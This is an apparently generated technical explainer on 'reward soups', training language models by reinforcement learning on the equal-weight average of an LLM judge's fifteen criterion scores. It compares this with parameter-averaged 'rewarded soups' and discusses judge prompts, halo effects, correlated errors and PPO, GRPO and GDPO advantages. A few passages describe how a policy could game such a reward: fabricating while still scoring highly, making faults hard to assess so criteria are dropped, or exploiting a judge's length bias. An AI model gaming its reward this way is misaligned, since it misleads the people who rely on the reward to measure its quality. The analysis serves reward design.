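# Reward soups: training language models on the equal-weight average of a judge's scores

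## What a reward soup is, and the two methods that share the name

A reward soup is a way of training a language model by reinforcement learning. A second language model, the judge, scores each response on several criteria, such as accuracy or candor, and the plain average of those scores is the reward that training tries to increase. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the practice this name in *STAGE*, where they used it with fifteen criteria as a baseline for their own method. The practice is older than that name. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had already used the name, in *Rewarded soups*, for averaging the parameters of several trained models, and they treated a weighted sum of rewards as the competing method.

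### Reinforcement learning with a judge

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some responses, and something outside the model gives each one a number, called the reward. An update then makes responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, written π in the formulas.

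Whether a reward is high depends on how well the policy usually does on that prompt. A reward of 0.7 is high if the policy usually gets 0.5, and low if it usually gets 0.8. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, and its size determines how large the update is. The most common algorithm in this literature, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far any single update can move the policy.

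There is a second brake. Every reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it freely can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy, which *Model Soup for Better RLHF* describes, is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and to subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then tries to maximise

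average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward, π_ref the frozen copy and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best solution would have a simple form, which *PoEM* (2026) sets out: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(R/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with 0.1 more reward than another then gains on it by a factor of exp(0.1/β). That is about 7.4 when β is 0.05 and about 1.6 when β is 0.2. These happen to be the two settings that Rame and colleagues used for their language models, the looser one for summaries and the tighter one for everything else.

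In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give any response a single score, which serves as the reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, treats this as the standard case. A judge is a general-purpose language model that replaces the reward model. It scores responses according to written instructions and stays fixed while the policy trains. The instructions can name any number of criteria, and the judge can return a separate score for each. With K criteria, a response's scores form its score vector, (r₁, …, r_K).

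### From several scores to one

PPO needs one number, not a list. The simplest way to get it is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A reward soup gives every criterion the same weight:

R = (1/K) Σ r_i

In this example, a judge scores three responses to one prompt on three criteria, each from 0 to 1. The last column uses the mean of the three rewards, 0.694, as the expected reward.

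| Response | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Candor | Average (reward) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | +0.056 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.750 | +0.056 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.583 | −0.111 |

The update pushes A and B up by the same amount, although B is much less candid about what it does not know, because B's high accuracy and helpfulness compensate for its low candor. Every weighted sum with more than one positive weight allows this kind of compensation, and the weights determine how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. With half the weight on candor and a quarter on each of the others, B's score would fall to 0.625 and A's would stay the same.

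The scores alone don't determine whether A or B is the better response, because each beats the other on at least one criterion. A dominates C, because it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on two. A therefore has the higher weighted score whatever the weights, unless all the weight is on helpfulness, where the two tie. Whole policies can be compared in the same way, using each policy's average score on each criterion over many prompts. The policies that no other attainable policy dominates form the Pareto front, where no criterion can improve without another getting worse.

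The policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights always lies on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. The weights determine which point of the front training aims at, and somebody has to choose them before training starts, even if they choose equal weights.

The learning algorithm receives only the average, not the separate scores. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that any problem with a weighted sum of rewards is equivalent to an ordinary problem with a single reward, and concludes that the sum gains nothing over using one reward function. That is right about the mathematics of the optimisation, but it leaves out a practical benefit, which is that people can still read the separate scores.

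### Soups of parameters and soups of rewards

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced the word "soup" to machine learning in *Model soups*. Researchers usually fine-tune a large model many times with different settings, keep the run that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. *Model soups* instead averaged the runs, parameter by parameter, into one model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. With 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, the best single run reached 80.38% accuracy on the ImageNet test and 47.83% on a set of harder variants. The uniform soup, a plain average of all 72, reached 79.97% and 51.45%. A greedy soup, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03% and 50.75%. All the runs used the same training objective, and the method does not involve a reward.

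Rame and colleagues applied the averaging to models trained on different rewards. Their rewarded soup starts with N copies of one pre-trained model and trains each by reinforcement learning on a different reward. It then averages their parameters, θ = Σ λ_i θ_i, using non-negative coefficients λ_i that sum to one. Anyone who wants more of the first quality can raise λ₁ and check the result on some samples, without further training. The method relies on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. When models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores, weighted by the same coefficients. This does not hold for models trained from scratch.

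The paper compares its method with multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which first forms the weighted sum Σ μ_i R_i and then trains one policy on it. A trainer who does not yet know what users will prefer has to repeat this for many weightings, and the paper's main objection to MORL is the computation this requires. The paper says that MORL "interpolates the rewards" while its own method "interpolates the weights", meaning the network's parameters. The word "weights" is easy to misread here because the coefficients μ_i are also called weights.

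Tong and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for optimising "linear mixtures of reward signals", but that phrase describes the paper's baseline, not its method. In their experiments, "Reward Soups" is a single PPO run on the sum of fifteen scores, each weighted 1/15, with no parameter averaging. In the 2023 paper's terminology, this is a MORL run with equal weights.

Other papers keep the older sense. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) and *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) both use "Rewarded Soups" for mixing the parameters of separately trained policies, and both call training on a combined reward MORLHF (MORL from human feedback). *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), from the same month as *STAGE*, lists the two as different methods. *STAGE* seems to be alone in using the name for training on an equal-weight average of scores, but the practice itself is not rare. *Improving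 LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on the unweighted mean of three quality scores, with a fixed penalty for invalid output, and calls the reward R_avg. A judge's parameters can also go into a soup. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) combined three legal reward models into one by adding together their parameter updates. The combined model came close to the specialist at checking legal content (65.77 against 66.32) but fell well behind the specialist in style (69.75% accuracy against 81.75%).

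A *reward soup* averages a judge's scores, while a *rewarded soup* averages model parameters. Good results for rewarded soups are therefore not evidence for averaging scores, unless the same experiment also tested the averaged reward and it did as well.

### What happened when the two methods met

Rame and colleagues tested both methods in the same experiment. They used PPO to train LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and another scored whether it was faithful to the source. They trained one policy on each reward and a third on the average of the two, (R₁ + R₂)/2. Varying the mixing coefficient between the first two policies from 0 to 1 traced a curve of trade-offs, and the third policy landed on that curve.

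They also trained policies on a range of other weightings, which gave a second curve. They compared the two curves by hypervolume, which in their version is the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Averaged parameters (rewarded soup) | Weighted rewards (MORL) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The weighted rewards did better on news, where their area was about 7% smaller, and worse by less than 1% on Reddit, so neither method was consistently ahead. This is encouraging for someone who already knows they want an even balance, because one run on the averaged reward reached a trade-off that the rewarded soup needed two runs to reach. With fifteen criteria, the rewarded soup would need fifteen runs and the reward soup still only one. When the balance is unknown, the rewarded soup is the one that saves runs, because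 it supplies the whole curve and the reward soup supplies a single point on it.

However, "on the curve" is a weaker claim than "on the Pareto front". Nobody knows the true front for a language model, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that they use the weighted-reward runs as a stand-in for it. Their result shows that the two methods agree, but both could still fall short of the true front. They found signs of this in an image-captioning experiment, where mixing in the parameters of the policy trained on the averaged reward pushed the rewarded soup's curve further out.

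There is a theoretical reason to expect rough agreement. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy for reward r_i is the reference model multiplied by exp(r_i/β). The exponential of an average is a product of roots, so the ideal policy for the equal-weight average is

π* ∝ (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_K)^(1/K),

the geometric mean of the K specialist policies, rescaled. This is the equal-weight case of a general result in *PoEM*, and it assumes that each specialist is exactly optimal. It is an average of the policies' probabilities for whole responses. A rewarded soup averages parameters, which approximates an average of the models' predictions only while the specialists stay close to one another. The more the rewards pull in different directions, the further apart the specialists end up and the less reason there is for the two soups to match.

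The experiments support this, though most were not on language tasks. For an image generator with two rewards for beauty, the rewarded soup did better than training on a weighted sum of the rewards. When Rame and colleagues added a third reward, for images that pass a safety filter, the weighted sum did better. The filter flagged poor images less often, so the safety reward conflicted with image quality. On a task of locating small, medium and large objects in pictures, training on all three rewards together left the model's performance roughly unchanged.

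More recent results for language models come from *Evolutionary Soups*, which scores each policy by the weighted sum of rewards that its user is assumed to want. With three objectives, weighted 0, 0.2 and 0.8, training on the weighted reward beat the rewarded soup by 0.824 to 0.771 on summaries and by 0.816 to 0.758 on an assistant task. On a task with two objectives, weighted 0.1 and 0.9, it lost by 0.486 to 0.870. Much of that last gap probably comes from something other than the choice of method. When all the weight is on one objective, both methods reduce to training a single policy on a single reward, so they should tie, but on the two-objective task they scored 0.651 and 0.960. On the three-objective tasks, the gaps in this case were less than 0.015, which makes the result in favour of the weighted reward more believable, even though it rests on one training run per weighting against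 three for the rewarded soup.

None of this tests a reward soup as large as the one *STAGE* describes. Two rewards form only one pair that can conflict, but fifteen criteria form 105, and a policy can balance most of those pairs well and the rest poorly. Rame and colleagues used up to four reward models for their assistant task, but there they were showing that the parameters of four policies could be averaged. The summaries were also very short, between 16 and 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the two scores came from separately trained reward models. When a single judge gives every score for a long answer, its assessment of one quality may affect its scores for the others, and an experiment with two independent reward models can't detect this.

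## Scoring a response and averaging the scores

Tong and colleagues use Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, as the judge. In one query, the judge reads a response with a list of fifteen criteria and returns a whole number from 1 to 5 for each criterion. Each number is then rescaled linearly to a score between 0 and 1, and the average of the fifteen scores is the reward. Most of these steps could be done differently, and some of the alternatives change what the policy learns.

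### One response, from scores to reward

The judge replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a block of scores and a block of short comments. The prompt includes a sample reply, and this section uses its scores as a worked example.

| Judge's score | Criteria | Mapped score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Helpfulness, question assessment, multi-aspect analysis, candor, numerical sensitivity, balanced perspectives, creativity, ethical compliance, question answering | 1.00 |
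| 4 | Accuracy, reasoning quality, knowledge recitation, clarification behavior, step-by-step explanation, operational quality | 0.75 |

The formula r = (s − 1)/4 rescales the judge's score s linearly, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. If a response has rescaled scores of 1.00 on nine criteria and 0.75 on the other six, they add up to 13.5, and dividing by fifteen gives a reward of 0.90.

One more point on accuracy would raise its mapped score by 1/4 and the reward by 1/4 × 1/15 = 1/60, or about 0.017. The same is true for every criterion and at every level of the scale. The fifteen raw scores add up to a whole number between 15 and 75, so the reward can take 61 values. In another PPO baseline from the same paper, the judge gives a single overall score from 1 to 5, so the reward can take only five. With 61 values, two responses of slightly different quality are less likely to tie, and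 when they do tie, the reward gives no basis for favoring either one in the update. In practice, the reward may take far fewer than 61 values. If the judge gives only 4s and 5s, as in the sample reply, the reward has 16 possible values, all between 0.75 and 1.00. If the judge gives each response the same score on every criterion, the reward again has only five possible values.

The effect of a 1/60 difference in reward depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Under the ideal solution described earlier, if a response has 1/60 more reward than its rival, its probability relative to the rival's rises by a factor of 1.40 when β is 0.05 and 1.09 when β is 0.2. A one-point gain on a single overall score, mapped to [0,1] in the same way, adds 0.25 to the reward, which gives a factor of about 148 when β is 0.05. A value of β that suits one kind of reward may therefore be much too high or too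 low for the other.

When all the criteria use the same scale, mapping scores to [0,1] doesn't change which response gets the higher reward. For 1–5 scores, it divides every difference by four, which is equivalent to multiplying β by four. The mapping matters when the scales differ, because a raw 1–5 score has four times the range of a 0–1 score and can shift an average four times as far. Even then, as Tong and colleagues point out, a common range doesn't make the scores comparable in meaning or determine how much influence each one has.

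The map also makes every step the same size. In a longer version of the prompt, a candor score of 1 means the response fabricates something or pretends to be certain, and a 2 means it admits ignorance in a hesitant or vague way. A 5 differs from a 4 mostly in having better suggestions for finding the answer elsewhere. Both steps add 1/60 to the reward, though most people would care much more about the first.

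### Which criteria, and how many

When the criteria are weighted equally, a quality that appears in two of them counts twice, so choosing the criteria also means choosing the weights. The fifteen criteria overlap in several places. In the longer prompt, a 5 for reasoning quality requires logic that is structured step by step, and a 5 for step-by-step explanation requires much the same. Setting out the steps therefore raises both scores, which together make up 2/15 of the reward. Ethics also counts twice, since question assessment covers whether the user's question is valid, ethical and clear.

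Similar wording can also give two criteria the same errors. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted a model of overall response quality to a judge's verdicts, then checked whether the verdicts on pairs of criteria were still correlated after accounting for quality. Among the pairs with the most similar text, the share that were still correlated was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

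One remedy is to group similar criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this for a method that randomly leaves criteria out of the reward during training. If a requirement appears in r criteria and each is dropped independently with probability f, the requirement disappears with probability only f^r, so the method drops the whole group together. An equal-weight average could use the same groups by averaging within each group first and then across groups.

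In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend keeping some repetition among criteria. For each prompt, they have a language model write three to seven criteria in each of five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), and they remove only exact duplicates. They argue that when several roles produce nearly the same criterion, the agreement may be a sign that it matters. This argument doesn't apply to a single list like the fifteen, which involves no agreement between separate evaluators. It is open to doubt even in their set-up, because one model plays all five roles.

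Their main concern is the opposite problem, missing criteria. For a request to analyze every company listed on NASDAQ, criteria written from one generic viewpoint rewarded listing all the companies. The criteria written from the five roles rewarded admitting that the task was impractical and narrowing its scope. On three preference benchmarks, the five-role criteria picked the better response 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative tested. As a training reward, they beat the best single-role criteria by 1.7 points on one test and 3.4 on another.

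Writing criteria for each prompt is now common. In Rubrics as Rewards, a method that cameronrwolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 self-contained yes/no criteria per prompt. These can be much more specific than "accuracy". A fixed list takes less work and lets people track one quality, such as candor, across all prompts throughout a run.

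Each extra criterion also reduces the weight of the others. Dropping from 5 to 1 on one criterion lowers the reward by 0.20 when there are five criteria, and by 0.067 when there are fifteen. With fifteen, a response that gets a 1 for candor because it fabricates an answer, and a 5 on everything else, gets a reward of 0.933. That is higher than the 0.90 for the sample reply above, which has no score below 4.

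### Names alone, or a definition for every score

The reward-soup prompt gives the judge the names of the fifteen criteria and one general scale, on which 5 means that the response fully meets the requirement and 1 means that it fails to. Some of the names are clear on their own, but "Operational" isn't. The longer prompt, which Tong and colleagues wrote for two of their other baselines, briefly describes each criterion and defines each of its five scores. In that prompt, the operational criterion covers whether an output can be executed and is efficient and clear.

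Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how much such definitions help. They had ten judge models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, using prompts of three lengths, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. For sentiment, prompt length made almost no difference. For toxicity, the longest prompt reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale and raised agreement with the humans from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with each other less about toxicity than about sentiment, so definitions seem to help most where the quality is a matter of opinion. Candor, creativity and balanced perspectives are probably closer to toxicity in this respect.

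*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also supports detailed prompts. They made the judges' scores of chat responses considerably more consistent, and asking for reasoning before the score increased consistency further. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which long or complex prompts made judges less accurate, and defining five scores for each of fifteen criteria puts 75 definitions into one prompt.

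Two details of the short prompt look like mistakes that would be easy to fix. First, the sample reply gives all fifteen scores before any of the comments. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that follows this order writes every score before any justification, and the comments can't improve the scores. cameronrwolfe notes that a judge is more accurate when it writes an explanation before the score. In the evaluation prompt from *MATO* (2026), a paper on personalized alignment, the judge reads one criterion with a definition of each score, writes a brief justification and then gives its score. Second, the sample reply contains only 4s and 5s, so a judge that imitates it will use a narrow part of the scale. The sample in the longer prompt runs from 1 to 5.

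### Graded scores or yes/no

Five points is a reasonable scale, though there is no strong evidence that it is the best. On three criteria for chat responses, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that a five-point scale was modestly more reliable than a three-point one and that seven points brought no consistent further gain. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared four other scales and found an advantage for finer ones. After rescaling, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. The −3 to 3 scale made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. In the worst case, changing the scale alone moved a judge's bias by 0.93 points. The linear map doesn't remove these effects, so criteria that are averaged into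 one reward should use the same scale where possible.

With a yes/no criterion, the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Such criteria work best for things a response either contains or doesn't. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Each medical question has its own list of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points. The judge passes or fails the response on each criterion separately, and the points for the criteria it satisfies add up to its raw score. In an example about chest pain, a response earns two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, two for mentioning the emergency services, and one for listing warning signs.

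The same example mistakenly gives −2 points to the criterion "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", so by the stated rule a response would lose two points for being safe. A criterion with negative points has to describe the fault it penalizes.

Yes/no scores make a coarser reward. The average of fifteen equally weighted yes/no scores has 16 possible values, and the average of three has only four, so all the responses to a prompt can easily tie. Ahmadi and colleagues left out questions with very few criteria for this reason. They also replaced the raw sum with continuous reward functions that preserve partial credit and account for the number of criteria. On 500 held-out questions about the heart, accuracy rose from 0.362 for the base model to 0.502 for the trained model, close to the 0.508 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. An independent clinician rated 61% of the responses clinically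 acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The improvement supports the pipeline as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of yes/no judging, because the trained model had also gone through a round of supervised training that the base model had not.

### Criteria that do not apply, and replies that fail

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are irrelevant to some prompts, such as ethical compliance to a math question. They had the judge mark which of the fifteen criteria each prompt could usefully test, then used the marks to select 20,000 prompts with balanced coverage. The reward doesn't use the marks, so all fifteen scores count for every prompt.

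A math answer therefore gets a score for creativity. If the judge gives every answer to that prompt the same creativity score, the ranking doesn't change, but a fifteenth of the weight has no effect. If the scores vary, the policy earns reward for differences that don't matter, such as ornament in a proof.

The alternative is to average only over the criteria that apply:

R = Σ m_i r_i / Σ m_i

where m_i is 1 if criterion i applies and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubric Dropout* uses a weighted version of this formula for the criteria it retains. If six of the fifteen apply, falling from 5 to 1 on accuracy costs 0.167, where it would cost 0.067 in the full average.

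Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave judges the option "Cannot assess / not applicable" on most of their tasks and left those verdicts out when computing accuracy. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but in training the policy could raise its reward by making its faults hard to assess. For example, the response with a 1 for candor and 5s on everything else has a reward of 0.933, which would rise to 1.00 if the judge decided that candor didn't apply. Setting each m_i once per prompt, before the policy writes anything, removes this incentive. The marks that Tong and colleagues already had would nearly serve this purpose, but they cover only the criteria on which responses are likely to differ, not all those that apply.

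A judge's reply can also be unusable because it isn't valid JSON, leaves out a criterion or contains a number off the scale. This may be rare. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, collected about 110,000 replies from twelve judge models, all of which parsed. But those replies were at most 100 tokens long, and fifteen scores with fifteen comments leave more room for error. The study moved off-scale numbers to the nearest permitted value, using a rule fixed in advance.

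When the judge's reply is unreadable, the usual fix is to ask again and, if that fails, to leave the response out of the update. Giving the response a reward of zero is worse, because one that should have scored 0.90 would count as the worst possible response, and the policy would learn to avoid it because of the judge's mistake. If the failures happen more often with certain content, such as code full of brackets and quotation marks, the policy would learn to avoid that content too. Invalid output from the policy itself, however, may well deserve a penalty. When only one score is missing, asking again is also better than averaging the other fourteen, which brings back the problem of the changing denominator.

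### One call or fifteen

One pass over 20,000 prompts, with one response each, takes 20,000 calls to the judge if it scores all fifteen criteria together and 300,000 if each criterion gets its own call. Separate calls raise the cost, but by much less than they raise the number of calls, as Rao and Callison-Burch found when they ran judges both ways. The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect.

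Halo is a term from research on human raters. Someone who likes an essay overall tends to score its grammar, structure and argument all a little too high. High correlations between a judge's criteria are easy to find. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reported correlations above 0.93 for most criteria with popular judges on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reported correlations of 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60, among five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities, which suggested two or three underlying factors. But good responses tend to be good in several ways at once, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the judge is at fault.

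Sunkavalli tried to estimate how much of the correlation between criteria is due to halo. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five official criteria, scoring all five criteria in one call. The raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. The remaining correlation, the estimate of halo, averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

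Human raters did no better on this evidence. Judges and trained human raters scored the same traits on two sets of English essays. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how the model is fitted. In an analysis without the judges, the same human raters had halos between 0.00 and 0.26.

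When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. This test was exploratory and not preregistered. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, gives some independent support. Scoring all criteria in one call affected models unevenly but generally made them less sensitive to cases where one response was better on one criterion and worse on another. The joint prompt had told the judge to treat each criterion separately, so that instruction alone did not prevent this.

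This is a particular problem for a reward soup, because explicit aggregation (scoring the criteria separately and combining the scores by a formula) is supposed to pick up exactly those trade-offs, and a joint call blurs them. But separate calls don't turn a weak judge into a good one. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges in both modes on nine sets of human-labeled responses, and the mode didn't change any of their main conclusions about accuracy or shared errors. For fifteen criteria, a compromise is to make a few calls, each scoring a few dissimilar criteria, though none of these studies tested that.

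### What averaging does to the judge's errors

Averaging has one statistical advantage over a single score, which is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how far they move together. Suppose that the error in each of the K mapped scores has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

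σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it is. Dividing σ² by this variance shows how many independent scores the average is worth, and that number can never exceed 1/ρ. With fifteen criteria:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean | Worth this many independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07σ² | 15 |
| 0.16 | 0.22σ² | 4.6 |
| 0.31 | 0.36σ² | 2.8 |
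| 0.5 | 0.53σ² | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ² | 1.1 |

The rows for 0.31 and 0.16 use Sunkavalli's halo estimates for joint and separate calls, respectively. If those estimates held for fifteen criteria, separate calls would have about 40% less error variance than joint calls. At a correlation of 0.31, even an unlimited number of criteria would be equivalent to only 3.2 independent scores, so adding criteria is a poor way to reduce noise.

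The true correlation is probably higher than these estimates. The statistical model treats whatever the judges and the human reference share as the essay's quality, so an error that most judges make doesn't fully show up as halo. Such errors are common. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on criteria with graded levels, judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

Panels of judges have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of thirteen judges. This caps a panel of any size at about two independent judges, or 1.4 at the highest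 correlation. These figures are for different models answering the same question, so they don't transfer directly to one model answering fifteen questions, but they show that errors can be strongly correlated even across models.

Averaging isn't needed to correct a judge that is equally harsh on every response, because the harshness cancels when training subtracts the expected reward. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all of them correlated about equally well with the human scores. A difference like that does little harm unless the judge changes during a run. One version update alone lowered the scores by 133 points. An open-weight judge such as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct avoids this risk, because no provider can replace it without notice.

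Averaging doesn't remove errors that are shared by all the criteria. If a judge adds 0.05 to every criterion's score for a long answer, the average also rises by 0.05, and training rewards the policy for writing longer answers. Asking the same judge several times doesn't remove this bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

Averaging can shrink the signal as well as the noise. If one response is better than another by the same amount on all fifteen criteria, the average keeps the full difference while some of the noise cancels, so the comparison becomes more reliable. If the response is better only on candor, by an amount d, the average differs by only d/15. With independent errors, the noise shrinks only to 0.26σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about a quarter of that for the candor score alone. At ρ = 0.5, it is about one eleventh. An equal-weight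 average is therefore good for detecting general improvement but poor for detecting a change in a single quality, and a policy can become less candid for some time before the reward shows it.

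## From the average to the policy update

To turn a reward of 0.90 into an update, the training algorithm must compare it with the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. PPO, which Tong and colleagues used for their reward soup, trains a network to predict this usual reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the newer work on multiple rewards uses, estimates it from other responses to the same prompt. The choice of algorithm affects how much each criterion counts, even when all the weights are equal.

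### Two ways to compute the advantage

PPO trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. The value model predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which also uses the predictions at later tokens to make the advantages less noisy.

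GRPO has no value model. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, which form the rollout group, and the algorithm applies group normalisation to their rewards:

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token of response j gets the same advantage, A_j. The table below adds a response D to the three from the first section. The PPO column assumes the value model predicted 0.65 for this prompt. The GRPO column uses the group's mean, 0.625, and standard deviation, 0.160. All standard deviations calculated in this section use G − 1 in the denominator.

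| Response | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Candor | Average | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | +0.100 | +0.78 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.750 | +0.100 | +0.78 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.583 | −0.067 | −0.26 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.417 | −0.233 | −1.31 |

Both algorithms then turn advantages into an update in much the same way. The GRPO objective in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Raising the objective therefore makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely. The objective also clips the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in A by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective further, and neither does lowering the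 probability of a token in D by more than 20%.

PPO implementations often subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, as verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains. In GRPO, the penalty is therefore weighed against the normalised advantages rather than the raw scores. Dividing by 0.160 multiplies every difference in the example by about six, so a β of 0.05 restrains the policy on this prompt about as much as a β of 0.008 would with raw rewards. A β that works in PPO can be far too weak in GRPO.

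### Different responses, same advantage

A and B tie in both columns, as they did in the first section, and no choice of baseline can separate them. Fifteen criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow about 30.5 billion score vectors but only 61 averages.

Group normalisation also discards the size of the differences between responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO* with two responses and two yes/no rewards, so that each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071, and so do totals of 0 and 2 or 1 and 2. They argue that 0 against 2 should produce a stronger update than 0 against 1, because the better response satisfies two requirements instead of one.

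This second loss doesn't depend on having several criteria, and would also occur with a single reward graded 0, 1 or 2. It is worst with two responses, where only one non-zero result is possible. In a larger group, normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. In the example above, D is five times as far below the mean as C, both before and after normalisation.

Their remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which reverses the order of the two steps. It normalises each criterion within the rollout group first and then adds up the results:

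A_j = Σ w_i · (r_ij − mean(r_i)) / std(r_i)

Here r_ij is response j's score on criterion i, and w_i is that criterion's weight. A final step normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the advantages from growing as criteria are added. Without that step, some training runs failed to converge. In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142, because each of the two rewards contributes 0.7071.

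GDPO gives the following rounded results for the group of four, with every weight set to 1 and before the batch step.

| Response | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Candor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.39 | 0.00 | +1.22 | +1.61 |
| B | +1.16 | +1.22 | −1.22 | +1.16 |
| C | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| D | −1.16 | −1.22 | 0.00 | −2.39 |

A now comes out ahead of B, although no one chose to give candor more weight. Accuracy happened to vary the most in this group, so dividing by its standard deviation shrank B's lead on accuracy. Suppose D had instead scored 0.75, 0.75 and 0.00. A and B would still have the same average, but GDPO would put B ahead by 1.68, mainly because D's zero widens the spread in candor, which shrinks A's lead on it. Under GDPO, how much candor makes up for a loss of accuracy depends on which other responses the policy happened to write, whereas the plain average keeps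 that tradeoff fixed.

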